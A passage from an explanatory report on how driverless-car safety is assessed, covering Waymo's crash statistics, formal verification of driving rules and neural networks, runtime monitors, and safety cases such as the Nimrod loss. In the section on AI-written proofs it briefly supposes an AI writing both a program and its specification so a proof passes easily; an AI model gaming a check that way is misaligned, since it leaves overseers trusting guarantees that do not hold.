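| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts come from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts. The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, even though it is also uncertain.

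Waymo's method comes from three peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The latest, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the paper's main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. At the human rate Waymo now uses, human drivers would have had about twelve serious-injury crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction implies about two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been from about 40% to 98%. The estimate has stayed similar as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

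At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant comparison. It reports three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so at most three were fatal, unless a case for which it could not obtain a police report adds to the total. With no deaths, the record would give just under 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below RAND's figure. One death would reduce that confidence to 79%, two to 57% and three to 34%.

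The record alone therefore can't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though it gives no sign that they kill more. The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, provided that the two are correlated for Waymo's cars as they are for human drivers.

RAND's rate is also a rough benchmark for these cities, because it is a national figure that includes freeways and motorcycles, and it changes over time. The American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and RAND later gave 1.12 for 2015. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses more recent figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. Over Waymo's distance, the American rate implies 3.7 deaths and the British rate 1.4.

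Researchers outside Waymo have checked part of its safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until an amendment to the federal reporting rules took effect in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes that human drivers would not normally report to the police. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Allowing for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes,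 the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. For injury crashes alone, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82%, and would still be 74% without a correction for crashes that people fail to report.

Empty cars could bias the result more in Waymo's favor, since a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. If all Waymo's crashes injured people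 as often as the crashes with passengers in Jang's study, the company would have had about 285 injury crashes, still 72% fewer than expected. Without the under-reporting correction as well, the reduction would be 59%. Waymo also notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare against. Koopman and Widen point out that a new robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and other equipment that many older cars lack, so it could have a better safety record than the average car even if its software drove worse than a person would in the same vehicle. They call this a "risk subsidy". Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars, over about 25 million miles, had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven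 cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. New equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, although the UN's rules use a competent human driver as their standard. Police record how many drunk drivers crash, but no one records how many miles drunk people drive. The choice of benchmark could matter a good deal, since alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures Kalra and Paddock cite. If we guess that competent drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. A company with a less striking record would have a smaller advantage over competent drivers, which would be harder to establish.

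Waymo's analysis is more open to inspection than most company data. Waymo publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the weights it gives to districts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The underlying data are harder to check, because the mileage comes from Waymo and operators write the crash narratives. Jang used a language model to classify those narratives and compared the results with the points of contact that companies record separately. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications of the narratives matched in only seven of them.

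The larger gap is that American companies must report crashes, but no federal rule requires them to report miles. Among the large operators, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. A mandate to report mileage could produce the missing evidence at little cost, because every operator already knows how far its cars have driven.

Software updates can make past mileage a poor guide to the current version's safety, and disclosure alone won't solve this problem. Waymo pools data from all its versions because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, but a regulator wants to know about the version now on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the earlier experience.

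How much of the old record carries over depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, 69 million clean miles were enough for the first version. An assessor who is certain that the second version is at least as safe needs no additional miles, one who is 99% sure needs another 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million. The same figures apply to a move from one city to another.

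Waymo's fleet now drives enough to test some safety claims quickly. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March. The cars were adding about 4 million miles a week that spring. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a new software version has serious-injury crashes no more often than human drivers takes about 14 million miles without such a crash, which the fleet would drive in less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, by which time the company would have replaced the software many times.

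Inferring safety from even a long driving record means assuming that failures happen one at a time. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Human crash statistics can't be used to estimate how likely such a cluster is, because hundreds of human drivers don't develop the same new fault overnight.

Evidence from a new city accumulates slowly at first. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In Atlanta it has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none. The comparison covers five areas with almost no snow and excludes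 freeways, so it provides little evidence about safety in snow or on freeways.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that a driverless car should do no more harm on average than human drivers, but they don't think this is enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but the only people it kills are children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a robotaxi rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone that way could not excuse it by citing a good record over the previous ten years, and they think a computer driver should also have to avoid negligent behaviour. They also object to shifting risk onto an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one such as road workers or people with disabilities.

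Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, proposes a decision rule in which average safety is one requirement among several. The others include defensive driving, obedience to traffic law and no substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group. A car has to meet all of them, so a company could not let its cars ignore red lights even if they saved more passengers.

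The reply is that total harm matters most, because the people a safer fleet saves are as real as those it kills, though nobody can name them. If a regulator withdraws the fleet in the school-bus example, deaths double, and the additional victims also include children. In a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and Groves modelled both options and found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for much better ones. Koopman and Widen respond that the public may not accept this trade, and that the later benefits are uncertain while the risks fall on people now.

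The two positions often agree in practice. Even someone who counts only total deaths wants a company to make its cars stop for school buses if it can do so at reasonable cost. The positions conflict when the fault persists and the only remedy is to take the cars off the road. Reducing total harm is then a strong reason to keep a much safer fleet running while the company works on the fault, but it doesn't excuse a company that has stopped looking for a fix. In either case, the regulator needs to know that the fault exists, which it can't learn from an average.

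Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. The figures are 9 against 65 for cyclists and 8 against 43 for motorcyclists. This suggests that the fleet does not protect its passengers at the expense of people outside the car. But these groups are broad, so a fault that injured two children a year at school-bus stops would be hard to detect among 183 injury crashes. A car that blocks a fire engine, or drives into a closed construction zone as the Waymos in one recall did, may not cause a crash and so may not appear in these figures.

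### Limited release

Collecting driving records, unlike collecting other evidence, exposes the public to the risk being measured. The zero-failure formula gives the expected number of failures. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the legal limit will, on average, have three failures over the distance needed to show that it meets the limit, whether the failures are deaths or scraped bumpers. If its failure rate is ten times higher, the expected number is thirty, although a regulator would presumably stop the trial long before then.

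A human backup driver reduces this exposure during testing, but also prevents many of the crashes that would have revealed the car's true crash rate. The developer can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. Companies also count how often backup drivers take control, but Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a fall in that number to a claim about safety.

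No company could therefore comply with a law that required proof of a low death rate before any driverless car carried passengers. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects and regulations designed from the start to change as results arrive. For example, a regulator could let a company drive two million miles without backup drivers and halt expansion if more than three crashes caused injuries. A fleet with Waymo's present rate of injury crashes would have about a 95% chance of passing, while a fleet no better than the human benchmark would have about a 6% chance.

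For this to work, the law would have to require companies to report both miles and crashes for each software version. The pilot would also provide almost no evidence about deaths. At the human rate, the chance of a death in two million miles is about 2%, so a fleet several times more deadly than human drivers would probably finish the trial without killing anybody. The decision to let the fleet grow would have to rest partly on other kinds of evidence.

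## Formal verification and what a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely written specification. Such a proof can provide evidence about a system before it operates, and it can cover situations that nobody will ever test. The specification states what must always or never happen, for example that a robot must stop whenever radiation exceeds a set level. The model describes how the system behaves, but usually omits much of the detail of the real hardware and software. A proof also needs assumptions about the surroundings, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

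If a proof is correct, its conclusion holds in every situation that fits its model and assumptions. Engineers need tests and measurements to find out whether the real machine fits them. They must also check whether the specification describes what people need.

### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that checks every state a model can reach. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to the design of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. A small supervisory controller slows the robot when the radiation dose rate passes one threshold. If the rate passes a higher threshold, the controller halts the robot until someone retrieves it.

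Suppose the engineers want to know that the robot never keeps moving above the higher threshold. The checker starts from the robot's initial state and follows every reading and command that could come next, then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. If some sequence breaks the rule, the checker outputs it, and the engineers have a specific fault to fix. If none does, the rule holds throughout the model. Testing covers only the sequences that someone tried.

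The number of states doubles with each component that can be on or off, so thirty such components have about a billion states. Engineers therefore usually check a simplified model.

In theorem proving, a person or a program derives the conclusion step by step from stated definitions, and software checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. One proof can cover every possible speed and distance without listing states, but finding it has traditionally taken specialists a lot of work.

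Neither method can show whether the engineers chose the right rule. The nuclear robot halts where it stands, which may be the most radioactive spot on its route. Proof that it always halts would not be evidence that halting there is safe for whoever has to retrieve it.

### A proof about following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of provable driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, based the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They aimed to show that a car following the rules never causes a crash. They did not try to prove that it will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't escape another car that swerves into it.

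The first rule is not to hit the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*)

where

- *d* is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead (zero if the formula gives a negative number);
- *v* is the speed of the rear car, and *u* the speed of the car ahead;
- *t* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
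- *b* is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while braking to a stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 metres before braking, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

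The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too small, the car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it can do so without a collision. Since the car is then at a safe distance or stopped, the same reasoning applies whenever the gap becomes too small again. When several cars are nearby, the car works out its response to each one and obeys the strictest limit.

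The original proof was ordinary mathematics on paper. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that its rules were not written in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers translated the following-distance rules for the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that they prevent collisions. They then turned the model into program code through steps that preserve the proof, which narrows the gap between the model and the software that runs.

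Now suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². The safe gap becomes about 76.7 metres. If the rear car still keeps a gap of 56.5 metres, in the worst case it would hit the car ahead at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its guarantee depended on the rear car braking at 4 m/s².

The assumption about the car ahead can also fail. If that car hits a stationary lorry, it stops far faster than any brakes could stop it. In the extreme case of an instant stop, the rear car would hit it at about 14 m/s. To rule this out, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 81.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally under that rule. Even 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, longer than the two seconds many drivers learn, and in heavy traffic other cars would keep moving into it.

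They conclude that regulators should set these numbers, because the numbers define what one driver may reasonably expect of another. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption a developer has to consider but does not set their values. A regulator that set them would be deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

The proof also takes the gap and both speeds as known. For errors in sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues return to statistics. If two independent sensing systems each fail in one hour out of 30,000, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but heavy spray could degrade a camera and a laser scanner together. NASA's researchers found the same difficulty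 with separately written versions of a program.

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is a fixed series of calculations, so it is possible to prove things about it even though nobody wrote its rules. The standard example is a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One required property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

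To prove such a property, a verification tool takes a range of inputs and calculates limits on each neuron's output. These limits are often too loose. If two neurons each produce a value between 0 and 1 and the network subtracts one from the other, the tool may calculate only that the result is between −1 and 1, even if the two values always rise together and the true result is near zero. The tool then divides the inputs into smaller ranges and recalculates the limits, until it has proved the property for every range or found an input that violates it.

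When researchers first checked 186 properties that engineers wanted the aircraft networks to have, some checks took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools completed all 186 checks this year, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found exact inputs that violated the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

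Network size is less of an obstacle than it was. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Results on driving tasks were mixed. For a small object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, the tool proved 66 of 72 properties. For three networks that read traffic signs, it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties and left the other nine unresolved.

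The tools themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one image benchmark, the tool that came tenth overall reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. The tenth-placed tool's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools.

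Rounding can also make a computer behave differently from the model that was verified. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at each step, and two computers may round differently. The organisers made their verdicts repeatable by running every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could still get a different verdict on another system.

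### Why "detects every pedestrian" is hard to specify

The aircraft properties are easy to write down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A car's camera produces a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. To specify "detects every pedestrian", someone would have to define which of those grids show a pedestrian. People can label examples, but nobody has a mathematical definition that includes a foot visible beneath a parked van and a child in a costume but excludes a life-sized figure on a poster. A program that could decide every case correctly would itself be the detector that engineers are trying to build.

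Researchers therefore prove a substitute called local robustness. They prove that the network's answer for one labelled picture stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some strange failures, but it covers very little of what happens on a road. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change a great deal, and the proof no longer applies. In one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the tools had to prove that a network still recognised an object when the camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

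Another benchmark uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle ahead, given its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool can try to prove that the first network estimates the distance correctly for a range of these settings. The best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and refuted 12. A proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, so it provides no evidence about fog if the generator cannot produce foggy pictures.

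The behavior of the whole car can be easier to specify than that of its camera-based detector. "The car does not touch a person" is a statement about positions, which engineers can write precisely. But to prove it, they need a model of how often and in what ways the detector fails, and that model has to come from data.

### A small monitor around a large system

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about a learned component by placing a simpler program between it and the controls. The nuclear robot's controller, for example, compares each radiation reading with two thresholds and ignores commands from the navigation software when the readings are too high. The proof has to cover only the controller, however complicated the navigation software is.

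In a car, a monitor could apply the following-distance formula to the gap and speeds measured by radar, and brake whenever the gap became too small, whatever the main driving software had planned. This would limit the harm the main software can do, but only for the hazard the monitor measures. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the monitor does nothing. The monitor also needs a response that is safe at any moment, but hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash behind the car.

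Monitors can also check whether a proof's assumptions still hold. A car whose formula assumes braking at 4 m/s² could estimate its tyres' grip and increase its following distance when the road is wet. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking such monitors to the written safety argument, so that a broken assumption reopens the claims that depend on it.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach on a robot arm meant to grasp debris in space. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance and monitored others while the arm operated. The monitors caught faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. The trials also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation could conflict with the limits of the physical hardware.

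### "Guaranteed safe" AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this method to AI in general by requiring developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would come from a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

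Driving is one of their examples. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would include other road users, the weather and the layout of the road. Monitors would check that conditions still matched the model and switch to a backup system if they didn't. The model could allow for any behaviour within a range rather than predict exactly what people do, as Mobileye's formula allows for any braking up to 8 m/s². The verifier would then have to show that the car is safe across that whole range.

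Sceptics doubt that anyone can make the world model accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This lower bound can become very small over many steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per second, it is 99.6% over an hour and less than 3% over a thousand hours. Most errors in the model would not injure anyone, but the proof can't show which ones would.

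Their second reply is that good world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have one itself. That may be true of the most powerful systems they worry about. The argument is less useful for a car, which can kill someone without any plan, because of something nobody thought to model. The overloaded phone network that stranded the robotaxis is a harmless example.

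They also argue that every method of assuring safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down. This helps outside reviewers, who can challenge a stated braking figure more easily than an unstated one. But some methods depend on their assumptions less than others. A record of driving on public roads depends on them less because it includes conditions that nobody listed.

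The Mobileye researchers made an argument about simulators that applies equally to world models. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software. A new version might, once in a hundred million hours, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model how people react to that, since the old version never did it. A world model can therefore become inaccurate when the software changes, even if the roads stay the same.

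Specialists in formal methods share some of these doubts. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. They say the main difficulties include unpredictable surroundings and components whose workings nobody can inspect.

### When AI writes the proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described proofs about software as very expensive because few specialists could write them. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and it has begun to. By late 2026, AI systems were proving research-level theorems in a form a computer can check.

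Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a tool called vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and entered it in the verification competition. It came second of 13, answering 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, while the winner answered 3,164. The organisers rejected none of vibecheck's answers. An older tool from the same university, which Bak had developed over several years, came eleventh.

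An outsider does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can examine once and use for every later proof. However, tools that verify neural networks still usually report that a property holds without supplying a proof that another program could check. The competition's organisers hope to require one eventually.

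Proofs that take less effort could also help with software updates, which make old driving records less relevant. A developer can rerun a proof on each new version, and for the aircraft networks that takes minutes. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) present a system that repeats the proofs when the model of a robot's software changes and adds the new results to the robot's safety argument. They tried it on four designs, including a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could start a fire. But if the requirements change, a person still has to write the new ones in a restricted form of English that the system can translate.

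Turning ordinary requirements into formal ones is becoming a larger share of the work, and Yan and colleagues describe language models' accuracy at this as limited. Mistakes are easy to miss because the proof will still succeed. For example, a car that never leaves its garage satisfies "never hit anyone". An AI that writes both the program and the specification could find less obvious ways to make a proof easy. AI can also help people find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise draft specifications and to produce cases where two drafts give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant.

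Proof is therefore likely to spread first where a good specification already exists. When an AI translates an old program into a safer programming language, for instance, the specification is largely that the new program should behave like the old one. Driving has few such specifications, and making proofs easier to produce does not reduce the work of measuring how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s².

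### Legal credit and a duty to prove

Existing standards encourage proofs more than they require them. IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted for cars, recommends formal methods at every safety level except the lowest, but companies can comply by other means. In aviation, a supplement to the main software standard lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. The European aviation regulator has also studied proofs about learned components with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins supplied the neural network verification competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools answered all 62 questions about them.

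Laws on driverless cars give little explicit weight to proofs. An American manufacturer may rely partly on calculation when it certifies a car, but the car must still pass if NHTSA tests it. The European and UN rules allow but don't require a manufacturer to include a proof in the evidence for its safety case.

A law that required companies to prove their cars safe would be unworkable, because nobody could state "safe" as a theorem. If it covered pedestrian detection, it would in effect ban cameras that rely on learned software. A duty to prove narrower properties is more realistic and could, for example, support a rule that a car must succeed in every scenario in a published range. A proof about the software that decides when to brake could cover every speed and gap in the UN's cut-in formula, but a track test would still have to show that the sensors and brakes perform as the proof assumes.

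Such a proof would be highly repeatable, since the regulator and the company could run the same checker on the same file and get the same result. It would also be independent, in that the regulator would not have to take the company's word for the mathematics. To make it accurate, the regulator would have to write the specification and set the assumed values itself. A company free to choose its own could assume good brakes in all weather and submit a valid proof that gives no assurance of safety on wet roads. The regulator would also need a way to confirm that the software in the proof is the software in the cars.

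The law could then require companies to report how often a proof's assumptions fail. A car can record each time a vehicle ahead brakes harder, or its own brakes perform worse, than the proof assumes. If that happened once in a million miles, a fleet the size of Waymo's would record about four cases a week, and the regulator could correct the assumption long before there were enough deaths to reveal the problem.

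## Safety cases and the people who review them

A track test, a driving record and a proof each support only part of the claim that a driverless car is safe. A safety case combines them into one argument. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writers break this claim into smaller ones, argue that the smaller claims add up to the larger one, and repeat this until evidence such as a test report can support each claim directly. They also state their assumptions, for example that the car drives only in one city.

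### A safety case for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, although the details vary by state. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. To show that its cars stop reliably enough, a company might make four smaller claims. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What someone has to judge |
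|---|---|---|
| The written rule matches the law and protects children | A lawyer's table of school-bus laws everywhere the cars operate | Whether to stop when the law doesn't require it, for example if the bus's lights have failed |
| The software recognises a stopped school bus from 40 metres away, far enough to brake gently from 50 km/h | 3,000 recorded approaches that the developers kept out of training, with no misses | Whether the recordings resemble the roads the cars will meet |
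| The software then stops the car and waits until the red lights go off | 200 runs on a track and 50,000 in simulation | Whether the simulator is realistic |
| If the software is unsure, it stops | Tests in which engineers cover a camera or feed in conflicting readings | Whether the engineers tried the failures that matter |

If the software makes 3,000 approaches without a miss, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one bus in 1,000. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could still drive past one every school day. The test results don't determine whether that rate is acceptable.

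Someone must also judge whether the four claims are enough to support the top one. Three of them are about the car's own software. If a remote employee who can overrule that software looks at a blurred picture and tells the car to go, the car could pass the bus even though every claim in the table is true. The argument therefore needs a fifth claim to cover this case.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason an argument might fail. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the car driving past a bus. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If all 3,000 recordings come from sunny days in Phoenix, the claim may still be true in Atlanta in the rain, but the recordings give little reason to believe it.

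### From reactors and oil platforms to software

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. In the 1970s, a British government committee on workplace safety supplied a general reason for using them. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, recount the committee's finding that when rules prescribed particular precautions, companies complied without thinking about other risks, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case instead requires the operator to find the risks and explain how it controls them.

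The approach spread after a gas explosion and fires killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator would have to show, among other things, that a refuge would protect workers from smoke and fire long enough for them to escape. Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for offshore operators in 1992.

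In the same decade, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed ways to draw the argument as a diagram, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal reasoning. In York's version, called Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles show claims, parallelograms show the reasoning that connects them, and circles show evidence. A reviewer can trace a claim to the test report that supports it, or see that the report is missing.

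### Methods for autonomous systems

UL 4600, first published in 2020, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, but not how well the vehicle must perform. It contains long lists of prompts on subjects such as unusual road users, maintenance and unexpected departures from the ODD. Koopman and Widen point out that, under the standard, a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable by the definition in its own safety case. The developer therefore sets the threshold and also argues that the vehicle meets it.

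York has published two methods. One, AMLAS, is for individual components that use machine learning. Developers who follow it must argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the school-bus detector, they would have to explain why the 3,000 recordings include enough rain, dusk and buses half hidden by lorries.

The other, by Hawkins and colleagues, covers the whole machine. It splits the top claim in two, so developers must argue that the system is safe both within its planned operating conditions and when it leaves them. At certain points, they must also argue how much confidence the safety argument deserves, for instance by showing that a list of hazards is complete. The method covers only work done before release, so a company needs other procedures to keep the argument up to date.

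These methods are still new. A working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published assurance objectives for autonomous systems and acknowledged that they were not yet "proven through use". Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to make the case that a vehicle is ready.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025; published in an SAE journal in 2026) lists twelve criteria that Waymo has proposed as a starting point. Each forms a branch of the company's safety case. Some cover engineering work, such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and the tracking of known faults. Others cover driving. For example, Waymo predicts how often its cars will crash and compares the result with human rates. It also measures the software's handling of sudden conflicts against a model of an unimpaired, attentive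 driver.

Waymo's criterion on traffic law covers school buses. Waymo checks that it has turned each rule into a testable requirement, that the software reaches a minimum score in each group of scenarios, and that the predicted rate of violations meets a target. Staff also examine a sample of individual events. A separate criterion covers cars that stop or get stranded where they delay other people.

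Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets. They also have no formula for combining the twelve results, because they think nobody can yet add such different risks into one number. The experts who run each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to the company's safety board. A poor result on one criterion does not automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases. The board can approve a release with limits, such as a cap on mileage or a slow introduction in each city.

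Waymo has its safety case written by safety specialists who did not develop the methods, and another reviewer checks it for bias. This makes the writers somewhat independent of the engineers, but all these people work inside the company.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

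The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from the official inquiry reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

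*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case failed. It left some 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so people assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as a formality. An independent adviser did not prevent this. Auditors of military safety cases generally tended to check whether people had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound.

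Lord Cullen had already found similar faults on the railways. He led the inquiry into the 1999 collision of two trains at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Witnesses told him that operators relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Within about a decade of Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, which recommended safety cases for oil platforms, they had become a paper exercise on the railways.

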